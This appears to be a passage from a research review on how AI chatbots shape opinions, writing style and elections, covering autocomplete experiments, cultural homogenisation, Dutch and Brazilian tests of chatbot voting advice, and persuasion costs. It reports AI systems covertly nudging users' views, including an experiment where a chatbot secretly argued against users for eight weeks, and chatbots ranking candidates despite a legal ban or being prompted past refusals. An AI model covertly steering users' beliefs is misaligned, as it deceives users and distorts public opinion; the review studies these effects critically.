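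Dolan (2026), *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two follow-up experiments on 2,582 people by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others. In the first, an assistant's suggestions favoured standardised tests in education. Its users ended up nearly half a point closer to that position on a five-point scale (about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100) than people who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect, so the influence does not come only from new information. About 30% of users accepted none of the suggested words, and their views shifted too.

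The second experiment measured opinions weeks before the writing task, which let the team track how each person's views changed. Views on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking all moved towards the position the assistant favoured. Warning people about the bias did not reduce the shift.

It is not clear why this happens. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or the assistant's arguments may be fresher in their minds. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that when writing with an assistant, people stop searching their memory for ideas and start evaluating and extending the ones on the screen. That would explain why even rejected suggestions have an effect.

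These results are a weak guide to what everyday writing help does outside America. Jakesch and colleagues recruited only in the United States. Dolan does not say where the later participants lived, but the topics included felon voting and standardised tests, which are common subjects of American debate. Jakesch was also on both teams, so a replication by other researchers, in another language, would be valuable. Neither team measured whether the effects lasted. Both teams also told their assistants to take sides, whereas Gao and colleagues found that most ordinary GPT-4o suggestions in their tasks were neutral on the values they checked.

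Writing help can also misrepresent opinions that have not changed. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political issues. ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek then wrote another version from the person's rating, notes or own paragraph. Participants could edit this version until it reflected their view, but they changed it only 23% of the time. In 63% of cases they preferred it to their own paragraph.

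Readers who did not know which version they were reading rated the writers of the AI versions 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales. These readers were also much more likely to think the writers were native English speakers. The writers seemed more alike on 22 of 29 traits, partly because the weakest paragraphs changed most. DeepSeek distorted the text in much the same ways as the American models. Anyone who judges public opinion from AI-assisted posts could therefore think people are more certain and more similar than they are.

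### The arithmetic of homogenisation

Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of views or expression. It can happen within a country, as people become more like their compatriots, or between countries, as national averages move closer together. Agarwal and colleagues found both in the essays they studied. With AI suggestions, Indians wrote more like other Indians and Americans more like other Americans, but the similarity between the two groups increased more.

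Suppose two countries of equal size have average opinions of 30 and 70 on a 100-point scale, and everyone moves a tenth of the way towards a chatbot's position of 60:

30 + 0.1 × (60 − 30) = 33

70 + 0.1 × (60 − 70) = 69

The gap between the countries falls from 40 points to 36, while the overall average rises only from 50 to 51. A survey that measured only the overall average would barely detect the change. The gap shrinks by a tenth whatever the chatbot's position. If that position were 90, the overall average would rise to 54, but the gap would still fall to 36. Differences between people in the same country would also shrink by a tenth.

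An estimated 17.8% of working-age people worldwide use generative AI. If that share of people in each country used chatbots, and only they moved by the same tenth, the gap would fall only to 39.3.

The two kinds of homogenisation can also occur separately. If each country had its own chatbot, positioned at the national average, people would become more like their compatriots while the gap between countries stayed at 40. Regional models may preserve differences between countries without preserving variety inside them. The opposite can happen when only some people adopt a foreign view. If everyone in a country starts at 30 and half of them move to 60, the country's average moves closer to the rest of the world, but its people are now split into two camps. A chatbot that mirrors each user doesn't pull people towards a single position.

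### The argument that local cultures will erode

Cultural erosion is a stronger claim than homogenisation because it means people lose local values, practices or forms of expression as they adopt those of another culture. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that chatbots are more dangerous in this respect than earlier tools because they act directly on language, which people use to reason and to express who they are. *Epistemic Subordination* (2026) argues that a model's default habits come from the people who wrote most of its training text, who had the education and access to publish online.

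Agarwal and colleagues also argue that users accept the default because it is quick, get used to it, and may come to see their own culture as inferior. They add that the text these users publish then trains the next models, which favour the same default more strongly. They call this a form of colonialism that profits a few Western companies without any government having to impose it.

The argument has several steps, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

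| Step | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Training text over-represents some languages | Counts of web pages | Measured |
| Models default to Western norms | Output audits | Supported, with exceptions |
| Writers take on the suggested style | Experiments on Indians, Japanese and Americans | Experimental support, within one session |
| Suggested wording changes opinions | Experiments with biased assistants | Experimental support, over a short time |
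| Writers' values and practices change | None | Conjecture |
| Readers pick up the style and pass it on | None | Conjecture |
| Model-written text narrows later models | Laboratory tests and mathematical models | Supported in principle, conjecture for whole cultures |

A model's defaults can also leave out a culture, and a test of the model's values would not show this. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) quotes a researcher who says that ChatGPT, if asked what gives life to the body, will not mention *okra* or *sunsum*, which the Akan people of West Africa consider parts of a person. The researcher does not want every answer to follow Akan ideas, but fears that people will stop encountering them. This is one person's observation. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a paper on how models develop during training, notes that nobody systematically measures which cultures models are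 most likely to erase or distort.

The step from style to values is the weakest part of the argument. An employee in Osaka could send blunt AI-written emails for years and remain just as polite in meetings. The opinion experiments make the step a little more plausible, since wording affected what people said they believed, but those were opinions on single issues, not values. Sakai and colleagues suggest that recipients of such emails may gradually adjust their expectations, but state that they measured only the emails. Testing this would require following writers and their correspondents for months.

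### Models that learn from model-written text

The final step in the argument is that a feedback loop could make small losses permanent. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) discusses model collapse, the decline in results when developers repeatedly train models on text from earlier models. Rare material disappears first. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a certain custom, and a model reproduces it at that rate. If a developer trains the next model on 1,000 texts from the first, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the custom, in which case the new model cannot learn it.

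Languages with little text are the most exposed, because a smaller sample loses more. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) warns that omissions from multilingual models could become permanent in this way, and *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that the process would erase small communities from the text that models learn from. The example assumes, though, that developers use only model-written text. If they keep the original human text, the custom stays in the training data. But new web pages mix human and model-written text, and developers would have to tell them apart.

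The loop also depends on people adopting what models produce. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer about 33% of the time when the AI's differed, and almost never when it matched. This supports one part of the loop, though judging faces is very different from writing about festivals.

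*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) describes the whole loop mathematically. When everyone uses one shared model, variety can fall very low, but writers' attachment to their own style, or models personalised to them, can preserve it. The two-country example behaves similarly. If everyone moves a tenth of the way towards the chatbot seven times, the gap falls from 40 points to 19, and with further repetition it keeps shrinking towards zero. If family, school and local media also pull people three-tenths of the way back to their starting point each time, the gap settles at 30. Whether cultures merge or only move closer depends on the strength of that pull, which nobody has measured.

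Texts written since ChatGPT appeared do not so far show a general loss of variety. *How Did Writing Change At CHI* (2026) examines 44 years of papers from a leading conference on human–computer interaction. After language models arrived, the papers' vocabulary became more varied, by 19% on one measure, and sentence lengths varied as much as before. But shared four-word phrases became about a tenth more common than in the previous decade. The results are probably mixed because writers use the tools unevenly and edit the output, so the sameness of a model's writing does not fully carry over into theirs.

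One apparent case of homogenisation turned out to be a measurement error. Fengming Liu reported that conservatives' comments on the discussion site Reddit became more alike after ChatGPT's release, but later withdrew the finding in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026). *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) explains that the measure gave longer comments higher similarity scores, whatever they were about. Conservatives' comments had been getting shorter until 2022, and when they stopped shrinking, this appeared in the scores as a shift towards similarity. Replacing every comment with a random one of the same length reproduced 81% of the effect.

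Agarwal and colleagues used a related measure, but the problem is less serious in their study because their groups wrote essays of similar length and they did not compare texts over time. The studies of conference papers and Reddit forums looked at English text, so neither can show whether Hindi or Portuguese writing has become less varied.

### Reasons to expect less erosion

Cultures usually change what they import. Restaurants in India, for example, sell pizza with paneer. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* predicts something similar for AI, with new hybrid forms that come from neither people nor machines alone. A new form erodes a culture only if it causes an old one to disappear. National styles have also survived decades of multinational companies and shared software. In Sakai and colleagues' study, Japanese emails written without AI were still clearly more indirect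 than American ones.

In the 1970s, critics of "cultural imperialism" had similar fears about film and television, warning that American programmes would replace local values. When Tamar Liebes and Elihu Katz later showed the American soap opera *Dallas* to groups from several cultures, the groups understood the same episode in quite different ways, which suggests that audiences did not just absorb what they saw.

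Television did change some norms, however. Robert Jensen and Emily Oster reported in 2009 that after cable television reached Indian villages, women became less likely to accept wife-beating or to prefer sons. This was not American influence, since the popular programmes were largely Indian soap operas about city life. Many people would also welcome the change. Anyone who argues that chatbots erode a culture therefore has to show that changes happen and say which of them are losses.

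The comparison with television has limits. Unlike a broadcaster, which sends everyone the same programme, a chatbot can adapt to its user. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-4o offered Indian suggestions once the text gave it an Indian context. But a chatbot can also finish a user's sentences, which television cannot do, and people may find it harder to distance themselves from words they have put their own name to.

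Chatbots could also help small languages. Someone who speaks a language at home but never learned to write it formally could get help writing a letter to the council in that language instead of switching to English. By 2023, Iceland's government was working with OpenAI to improve GPT-4's Icelandic, hoping to keep the language in use as more of life moves online. *From remembering to shaping* (2026), a study of people recreating shared memories in virtual reality, makes a related case for image models that learn from a particular community.

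The value of such help depends on how well the chatbot handles the language. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared answers from 23 models in 13 languages and found that their similarity depended much more on how well a model handled a language than on features of the language itself, such as its grammar. If that holds for smaller languages, the sameness their speakers see in today's models need not be permanent. But a chatbot that learned a language mainly from translations could keep people writing in it while replacing its idioms and forms of politeness with English ones.

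## Tests of chatbots before the Dutch and Brazilian elections

Tests of a chatbot's values have no agreed right answer, but testers can check its advice before an election against an outside standard. In October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority compared chatbots' advice with what the parties proposed. During Brazil's 2026 campaign, ITS Rio compared it with a law on what chatbots may say.

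### Typical voters in the Netherlands

About a week before the early Dutch general election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warned people not to let chatbots decide their vote. It had tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat. All four were built outside the Netherlands, and only Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, is European.

According to *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025), the authority wrote 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament, gave them to the chatbots and asked for voting advice. It compared the results with those of StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established online voting aids. Users answer about 30 questions, and the program finds the parties whose positions are closest to theirs. Anyone can check how the program reached its result, which is impossible with a chatbot.

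Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots' first choice was either the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats, in over 56% of cases. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80%. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the PVV at 30% and GroenLinks-PvdA at 25%.

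Fifteen parties had won seats at the previous election. If each had the same number of profiles, a tool that always matched a profile to its party would put these two parties first in about 13% of cases (2 ÷ 15). The chatbots did so more than four times as often. If all four answered equally often and one put the two parties first in 80% of cases, the other three still averaged about 48%, so one chatbot's bad result does not explain the difference. The authority did not say which chatbot had the highest figure, so its results do not show whether Le Chat did better or worse than the three American chatbots.

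Some errors were inevitable because neighbouring parties agree on many issues, so a profile written for the liberal party D66 might also suit GroenLinks-PvdA. But D66 and the conservative liberal VVD came first much less often than the two favourites. The Christian democratic CDA and the farmers' party BBB almost never came first, even when a profile matched their views exactly. Confusion between neighbouring parties doesn't explain this imbalance, because it would have sent about as many voters one way as the other.

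Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a language model predicts likely words, so it may name a prominent party on the user's side of politics as a safe choice. The PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA were forecast to win the most seats. This can be only part of the explanation, since the chatbots also recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with less media coverage, surprisingly often. In the Hungarian test by Liberties, ChatGPT never suggested the government's main challenger, even though that party also had plenty of support.

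The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports a similar problem in Denmark, with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini tending to favour certain parties when users ask whom to vote for.

The Dutch authority wants companies to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice, much as they already block requests for help with improvised weapons. Others have tried to build safer chatbots instead. Before Germany's February 2025 election, Michel Schimpf and colleagues launched Wahl.Chat, which answers from party manifestos and tells users when a manifesto does not cover their question. At Tilburg University, Naomi Kamoen has helped develop a chatbot that uses answers written in advance by researchers to explain difficult terms in a voting aid.

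Such tools could help people whom existing voting aids serve badly. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University, said that people who do not understand a statement in a voting aid may click at random. In his team's study, participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using a chatbot and to feel better informed afterwards. A complete ban on political answers would remove this benefit, although people who feel better informed may not actually be so.

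### What the Brazilian rule forbids

In January 2026, Justice Cármen Lúcia, then head of Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, said that chatbots could lead to the "contamination" of October's vote, The Star reports. In March, the court issued Resolution 23.755, which bars companies that offer AI systems from letting their chatbots rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates, parties or coalitions, even when a user asks. The chatbots also may not give opinions, state a preference or favour anyone "directly or indirectly".

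As ITS Rio notes, the rule doesn't define the four verbs, and no court decisions had yet settled their meaning. If a voter asks who is running for president, any list of names puts someone first, and a list ordered by poll results puts the most popular candidate first. It is unclear whether either list counts as ranking or prioritising, or is just a useful answer.

ITS Rio's decision to count any ordering as a ranking therefore affects all of its results.

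### The same questions in March, May and July

ITS Rio first put its questions to seven chatbots in March, before the court published the rule, and repeated the test in May. Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026), published in August, gives the results of the fourth round, which ran from 2 to 6 July. The table shows the share of replies that ranked or prioritised candidates.

| Chatbot | March (%) | May (%) | July (%) |
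|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0 | 100 | 97 |
| ChatGPT | 82 | 91 | 94 |
| Gemini | 91 | 91 | 82 |
| Perplexity | 100 | 91 | 76 |
| Grok | 100 | 82 | 100 |
| Claude | 17 | 55 | 100 |
| DeepSeek | 73 | 36 | 85 |
| Average | 66 | 78 | 90 |

On average, chatbots ranked candidates more and more often after the court told them to stop, but Meta AI accounted for the entire increase from March to May. Without Meta AI, the average fell slightly, from 77% to 74%. ITS Rio suspects that Meta's change of model in April caused the increase. If so, the increase was unrelated to the court's rule.

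Most chatbots' percentages in the first two rounds are based on 11 replies each, so ChatGPT's rise from 82% to 91% is a difference of one reply. Claude's and DeepSeek's percentages changed more, but in opposite directions.

The July figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones. ITS Rio had extended its questions about governors from five states to all 27. It found ranking in 93% of replies about governors and 81% of those about the presidency, so asking more about governors raised the average. With the earlier mix of five questions on governors and six on the presidency, the July result would have been about 86%:

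(5 × 93 + 6 × 81) ÷ 11 ≈ 86

That is still higher than in May. The July description of ranking also included replies that named only a few candidates without giving a reason for the choice. If the researchers used a narrower definition in May, the change could explain part of the remaining increase.

The averages also give Claude as much weight as ChatGPT, although far more Brazilians probably use ChatGPT. Cetic.br's *Usuários de Internet que usaram ferramenta de IA generativa, por ferramenta utilizada* reports survey results showing that 47% of internet users aged 16 and over had used ChatGPT, 42% Meta AI in WhatsApp and 30% Gemini. Weighting these three chatbots by those shares gives a ranking rate of 55% in March, 94% in May and 92% in July. This calculation is rough because the survey does not show how often people used each chatbot, and Meta AI may answer differently inside WhatsApp.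 Still, one company's change of model probably affected more voters than all the changes to Claude, Grok and DeepSeek combined.

None of this shows that the rule made chatbots worse, because ITS Rio did not make a comparison with a country that lacked such a rule. These rounds also show no sign that the rule reduced ranking overall.

### Poll results, recommendations and refusals

Very different replies can count as ranking. In July, Claude began every reply to a question about the best candidate by declining to give an opinion, then presented the candidates in some order, so its score of 100% does not mean it told everyone whom to vote for.

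Some replies went further. When ITS Rio asked in May which presidential candidate was best on crime, Grok's "practical recommendation" was to regard Ronaldo Caiado as having the best record on reducing violence at state level. It suggested Flávio Bolsonaro for voters who wanted a tougher national policy. It is hard to read the rule in a way that allows this. Asked who would be the best governor of São Paulo, Perplexity answered that Tarcísio de Freitas was the "strongest name". It cited polls and a betting market that gave him an 82.5% chance of winning, which measure who is ahead rather than who would govern best. Brazil had banned trading in such election contracts the month before.

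A single percentage doesn't show these differences, so a better test would report separately how often a chatbot lists candidates by a stated criterion, how often it singles one out and how often it recommends a vote. Listing candidates by a stated criterion may be harmless, because a voter who wants to know who is running needs some kind of list.

Under the strictest reading, a chatbot can comply fully by giving no useful answers, as Meta AI did when it earlier scored 0%. In March, it avoided political questions, and when ITS Rio asked who was running for president, it replied that it had found no specific information about candidates "this year".

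Factual errors were less common than rankings. ITS Rio found errors in 4% of replies in both March and May, but a few in March were serious. Perplexity answered that Brazil would not hold a presidential election in 2026, and DeepSeek listed Frente pela Vida, a social organisation, among people mentioned as possible candidates. Most of the errors in May were outdated details, such as a politician's former party.

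The count probably misses some misleading answers. In March, ChatGPT named Jair Bolsonaro as the right's leading figure in the presidential debate, although the electoral court had barred him from office until 2030. ITS Rio recorded no factual errors for ChatGPT in that round. The reply included a warning that the names could still change, so it was not strictly false, but a voter could easily have concluded that Bolsonaro was eligible to run.

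In July, errors were more common in replies about governors than about the presidency, and most common for states in the North and Northeast. These regions are poorer than the South and Southeast and get less national news coverage, which may leave a chatbot with fewer good sources. Voters there could get less reliable answers about the races where other information is hardest to find.

The share of replies with references to official sources rose from 12% in March to about 30% in May. Gemini, for instance, often ended its replies by sending users to the electoral court's website, but only after ranking the candidates.

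ITS Rio's questioning method also limits what the results show. Besides using new accounts, it started a new conversation for every question, which prevents earlier chats from affecting the answers and makes the rounds easier to compare. Real voters, however, may have told a chatbot a great deal about themselves, and they can keep asking after it declines to answer. A model that adapts to its user's politics may therefore appear more neutral in these tests than it does in regular use.

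### Longer conversations, voting machines and the order of names

Several studies in the weeks before the vote went beyond single questions. *Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor* (Panho, 2026) reports on one that covered 18,360 replies in 1,679 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Google's AI Mode, and found that these tools suggested candidates. The conversations averaged about 11 replies each, so a chatbot had many more chances to abandon an initial refusal than it did with ITS Rio's questions. This also makes the results hard to compare, because a chatbot that names a candidate in one reply out of 11 could look cautious if one counts replies but careless if one counts conversations.

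The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026) describes a study of eight chatbots and similarly concludes that their makers design them not to endorse anyone, but that the right prompt can get them to do so. Such a prompt may be unusual, so the result doesn't show how often the safeguard fails for ordinary voters.

*Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (Lopes, 2026) reports that the campaign group Eko found election misinformation and personalised answers, some of which suggested candidates. The newspaper Correio Braziliense ran its own test and found differences between platforms. A chatbot that suggests Lula to left-wing users and Flávio Bolsonaro to right-wing users could break the rule thousands of times and leave the totals almost unchanged.

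Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a Brazilian university and research institute, found that chatbots named Lula before Flávio Bolsonaro in 98.7% of the answers that mentioned both. In *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*, Caparroz (2026) stresses that this order does not indicate political preference. Lula was the sitting president and led many first-round polls, which are ordinary reasons to name someone first. Alphabetical order does not explain the result, since both "Flávio" and "Bolsonaro" come before "Lula".

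The order of the names could affect voters even if it has an innocent cause. Almost everyone who saw both names saw them in the same order, so any advantage from coming first would have gone to the same candidate. That advantage might be tiny, particularly since nearly every Brazilian already knows both politicians, and the FGV count cannot measure it.

Other researchers looked at trust in the election itself. Jair Bolsonaro spent years attacking Brazil's electronic voting machines without evidence of fraud, so a chatbot that treats their reliability as an open question could do harm without mentioning a candidate. InternetLab, a research centre in São Paulo, examined how chatbots responded to requests about the 2026 election. It concluded that they have reinforced distrust in the electoral system, as Mori (2026) reports in *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema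 eleitoral, diz estudo*. The Brazilian Report also found that chatbots mostly got the facts of the election right but cast doubt on the machines.

"Reinforced distrust" goes further than this kind of evidence allows, because InternetLab mapped chatbots' answers and not their readers' trust in the machines.

### The electoral court's response

The court required companies to explain in writing how they would comply. Under a separate order, Portaria 463, they had to describe the technical safeguards that keep their chatbots from favouring candidates or recommending a vote. OpenAI filed its plan on 16 August, seven weeks before the first round.

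Under the plan, OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, including training, usage policies, automated detection and human review, rather than a single filter for elections. Many of the plan's examples concern campaign misuse, such as asking ChatGPT to write messages urging a group of voters to support a candidate, which differs from a voter asking who would make the best president. The plan promises "adequate treatment" of requests to rank candidates, but its section on vote recommendations does not explain whether listing candidates by poll results would be adequate.

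OpenAI also cautions that the same prompt can produce different answers and that its safeguards cannot remove every risk. It says it is not responsible for candidate rankings that third-party apps display inside ChatGPT. These are reasonable descriptions of how the product works, but they make it hard for a court to decide whether a forbidden answer is a breach or an accident.

On 2 September, the court's advisory unit on disinformation told electoral prosecutors that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior" when users asked them to recommend candidates, according to The Brazilian Report. Two months earlier, ITS Rio had found that chatbots ranked candidates in 90% of replies.

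The two assessments may conflict less than they seem to. If the unit checked only whether chatbots refused to recommend anyone, Claude's July replies would have passed, whereas ITS Rio counted all of them as rankings. The companies may also have changed their products in the meantime. But the rule prohibits ranking and prioritising as well as recommending and suggesting, and Grok's advice on Caiado would violate all four prohibitions. If the unit considered only open endorsements, it applied a much narrower rule than the court wrote.

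Prosecutors also had evidence from ITS Rio's May report, which carries the document number of a federal prosecution file opened in 2025. The report's presence in the file does not prove a violation, and a company could reasonably argue that the court never adopted ITS Rio's definition.

*Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026* (Nascimento, 2026) criticises the lack of public tests of whether chatbots obey Brazil's rule. An official test with published questions and a clear definition of ranking would have made the disagreement between the unit and ITS Rio much easier to settle. *Digital platforms still fail to protect the integrity of elections, study says* (Conectas, 2026) describes a review signed by 66 organisations that found significant gaps in the companies' election policies. Reviewing these policies is useful but cannot replace testing what the companies' chatbots do.

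ITS Rio has started to fill part of this gap with an archive of chatbots' answers about the presidential race and all 27 contests for governor. It collects the answers daily, which could show whether they changed when a company filed its plan or replaced its model. Researchers, journalists and public bodies can request access. The archive's weakness is that the answers come through an API, the connection that lets other software use a model, rather than from the apps that voters use.

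### Who asks, and whether it changed their vote

A chatbot's skewed answers about an election matter only if voters ask it for advice. For *Would you trust an AI to tell you who to vote for?*, de León, Votta and colleagues (2025) asked 1,220 Dutch citizens before the October election how likely they were to seek advice from ChatGPT or another AI tool on candidates, parties or election issues.

| Age | Likely (%) | Maybe (%) | Unlikely (%) |
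|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 64.2 |
| 35–54 | 8.4 | 15.9 | 75.7 |
| 55 and over | 5.9 | 9.9 | 84.2 |
| All | 10 | 13 | 77 |

de León and colleagues estimate that about 1.8 million people in the country could be asking AI for advice. That seems to be a tenth of the whole population, children included. A tenth of the electorate would be about 1.3 or 1.4 million, still a large number.

Even this figure may overstate how many people let a chatbot choose their party. The question also covered advice on election issues, so someone who wanted an explanation of a housing policy could answer "likely". People also may not do what they say they are likely to do. But de León and colleagues point out that some may hide a habit they think others disapprove of, which would make the true figure higher. In the same survey, 69.2% worried about others getting incorrect political information from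 AI.

The Brazilian figures are less directly relevant. Cetic.br's *Painel TIC* surveyed 5,250 internet users in August and September 2025, a year before the campaign, and its figures on ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini cover use for any purpose. Among those aged 16 to 24, 63% had used ChatGPT and 56% had used Meta AI in WhatsApp, but it is unknown how many asked these chatbots about candidates.

*Mais de 58% dos brasileiros acreditam que IA vai influenciar voto* (Schelp, 2026) reports that more than 58% of Brazilians expected AI to influence votes. This measures what people expect rather than whether AI changes votes, and much of their concern may be about fake news and fabricated videos rather than chatbots' answers to voters.

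None of these Dutch or Brazilian studies measured whether chatbots' answers changed how people voted. The Dutch authority used invented profiles, ITS Rio, FGV and InternetLab examined chatbots' answers, and the surveys asked people about their habits and expectations. The experiments in Canada and Poland make it plausible that a chatbot could change some votes, but they recorded only what people said they would do.

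The Dutch election result does not show whether chatbots influenced voters either. D66, which the chatbots seldom put first, narrowly won the most votes, and the CDA, which they almost never recommended, rose from five seats to 18. The two parties they put first most often both lost seats. Chatbots clearly did not decide the election in favour of the parties they recommended, but they may still have moved some voters towards them, since nobody knows how those parties would have done if no one had asked a chatbot for advice.

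## From one conversation to a whole population

Researchers usually paid the participants in persuasion experiments to talk to a chatbot about a topic, but most people in a country never have that conversation. A rough estimate of the effect on national opinion therefore has to combine exposure with persistence and directional agreement:

population shift = share of people exposed on the topic × shift per exposed person × persistence × directional agreement

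Directional agreement can be measured as the share of exposed people whom the chatbot pushes one way minus the share it pushes the other way. This is 1 if the chatbot pushes everyone the same way, 0 if it pushes half each way, and 0.2 if the split is 60 to 40.

The formula simplifies by assuming that people who discuss a topic with a chatbot are as easy to persuade as everyone else. Lin and colleagues found that people more involved in politics changed their opinions less, and these people are probably the ones who bring up politics with a chatbot. The formula also ignores what people would have read otherwise. Someone who consults a slanted chatbot instead of a slanted newspaper may end up with much the same opinion.

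### How many people ask chatbots about news, politics and personal matters

About 10% of people use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, according to the University of Oxford's summary of the *Digital News Report 2026*. The university's Reuters Institute surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, including Brazil, Peru, Italy, South Korea and Thailand. Press Gazette reports that the figure did not rise in Britain or the United States, so the growth came from other markets, most of which are not English-speaking. Because the survey was online, its figures are probably too high for countries where many people are offline.

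News is a minor use of these tools. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* covered six countries, including Argentina, Denmark, France and Japan. In an average week, 34% of people used an AI tool, but only 6% used one for news. The institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) still describes the group using them for news as small but growing.

Fewer people encounter chatbot answers about any single political topic. A person who asks for news may want football results, and only about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat were about Chinese politics. Exposure may rise before an election, since 10% of Dutch citizens surveyed by de León and colleagues said they were likely to ask AI for advice on candidates, parties or issues.

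There is less evidence on moral advice. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. Practical guidance, information and writing made up 77%. If Brazilians' 140 million daily messages have the same mix, about 2.7 million of them are about relationships or personal reflection. Because the analysis counts messages, it does not show how many people ask for this kind of advice or how often they follow it.

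The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (2026) reports that 44% of active users trust AI-generated news, while only 4% regularly click through to the original sources. Most users would therefore not notice if a chatbot misrepresented a source, whether or not they trust AI-generated news.

People can also trust a chatbot without doing anything differently. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. They rated the chatbots as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but their donations did not differ. The chatbot in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, had been told to raise money, and it raised three times as much as canvassers did.

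### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion under conditions closer to ordinary use than a single persuasive conversation. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

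Eight weeks with the covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The 21 points are a change in the share of people who take a side, so they can't be compared with the 14-point average shift that Hackenburg and colleagues found on a 0-to-100 scale.

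The covert effect may be small because people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot. The 1-point figure appears to be an average over everyone who had the covert chatbot, including those who never raised the topic. If so, covert argument could still be quite persuasive when it happens.

The figure is also imprecise. With three groups of equal size, a simple comparison of averages would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would reduce the margin, but the true effect could still be anywhere from zero to more than twice the estimate.

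The abstract does not give the country or language of the experiment. The covert effect might vary between countries, since in the experiments on candidates, opinions shifted about three times as much among Canadians and Poles as among Americans.

Findings from other studies differ on whether ordinary conversations change opinions at all. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that telling a model to argue for a side made it much more persuasive. Ordinary informational conversations had no detectable effect, and the results ruled out any effect large enough to matter by the researchers' preset threshold. But in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), which used voice conversations, even a "non-directive" chatbot shifted opinions compared with a control group. Speech may be more persuasive than text, or the topics may have differed in how firmly people held their views.

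The best evidence on repeated use in a language other than English comes from Italy. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 people hold four weekly conversations in Italian about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. Each person talked to a model built outside Italy, by OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek or Mistral. People's conviction in their initial position mostly stayed about the same over the four weeks. Those who trusted AI more also reported changing their opinions more.

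This evidence is weaker than that from the eight-week experiment because every participant talked to a chatbot, so there was no control group. The website also suggested ways to challenge the chatbot, such as asking whether it was sure, which may have made participants more sceptical than usual. Of 2,545 people invited, only 814 completed all four conversations, and they may differ from those who dropped out.

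### The cost of persuading a voter

A campaign that wants to use open persuasion must first get people to talk to its chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimated what this would cost in the United States. In the paper's experiment, a chatbot raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower university fees charged to state residents. The increase was about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points after five weeks.

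The researchers then tried to recruit people through advertisements on Meta's platforms, both with and without a $1 reward. They divided the cost of each conversation by the lasting effect of 5 points, or 0.05 voters per conversation. With unpaid recruitment, for example, a conversation cost $3.68:

$3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74 per persuaded voter

| Method | Cost per contact | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
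| Chatbot, advertisement without payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid survey site | $2.39 | $48 |
| Campaign video on YouTube | $0.05 | $100 |

The chatbot looks cheaper under assumptions that favour it. Chen and colleagues assumed it would be as persuasive in real life as in the experiment, while the video would keep only 1% of its experimental effect. That 1% was the lowest estimate from 12 experts they surveyed. The median estimate was 14%, which would reduce the video's cost to about $7 per persuaded voter.

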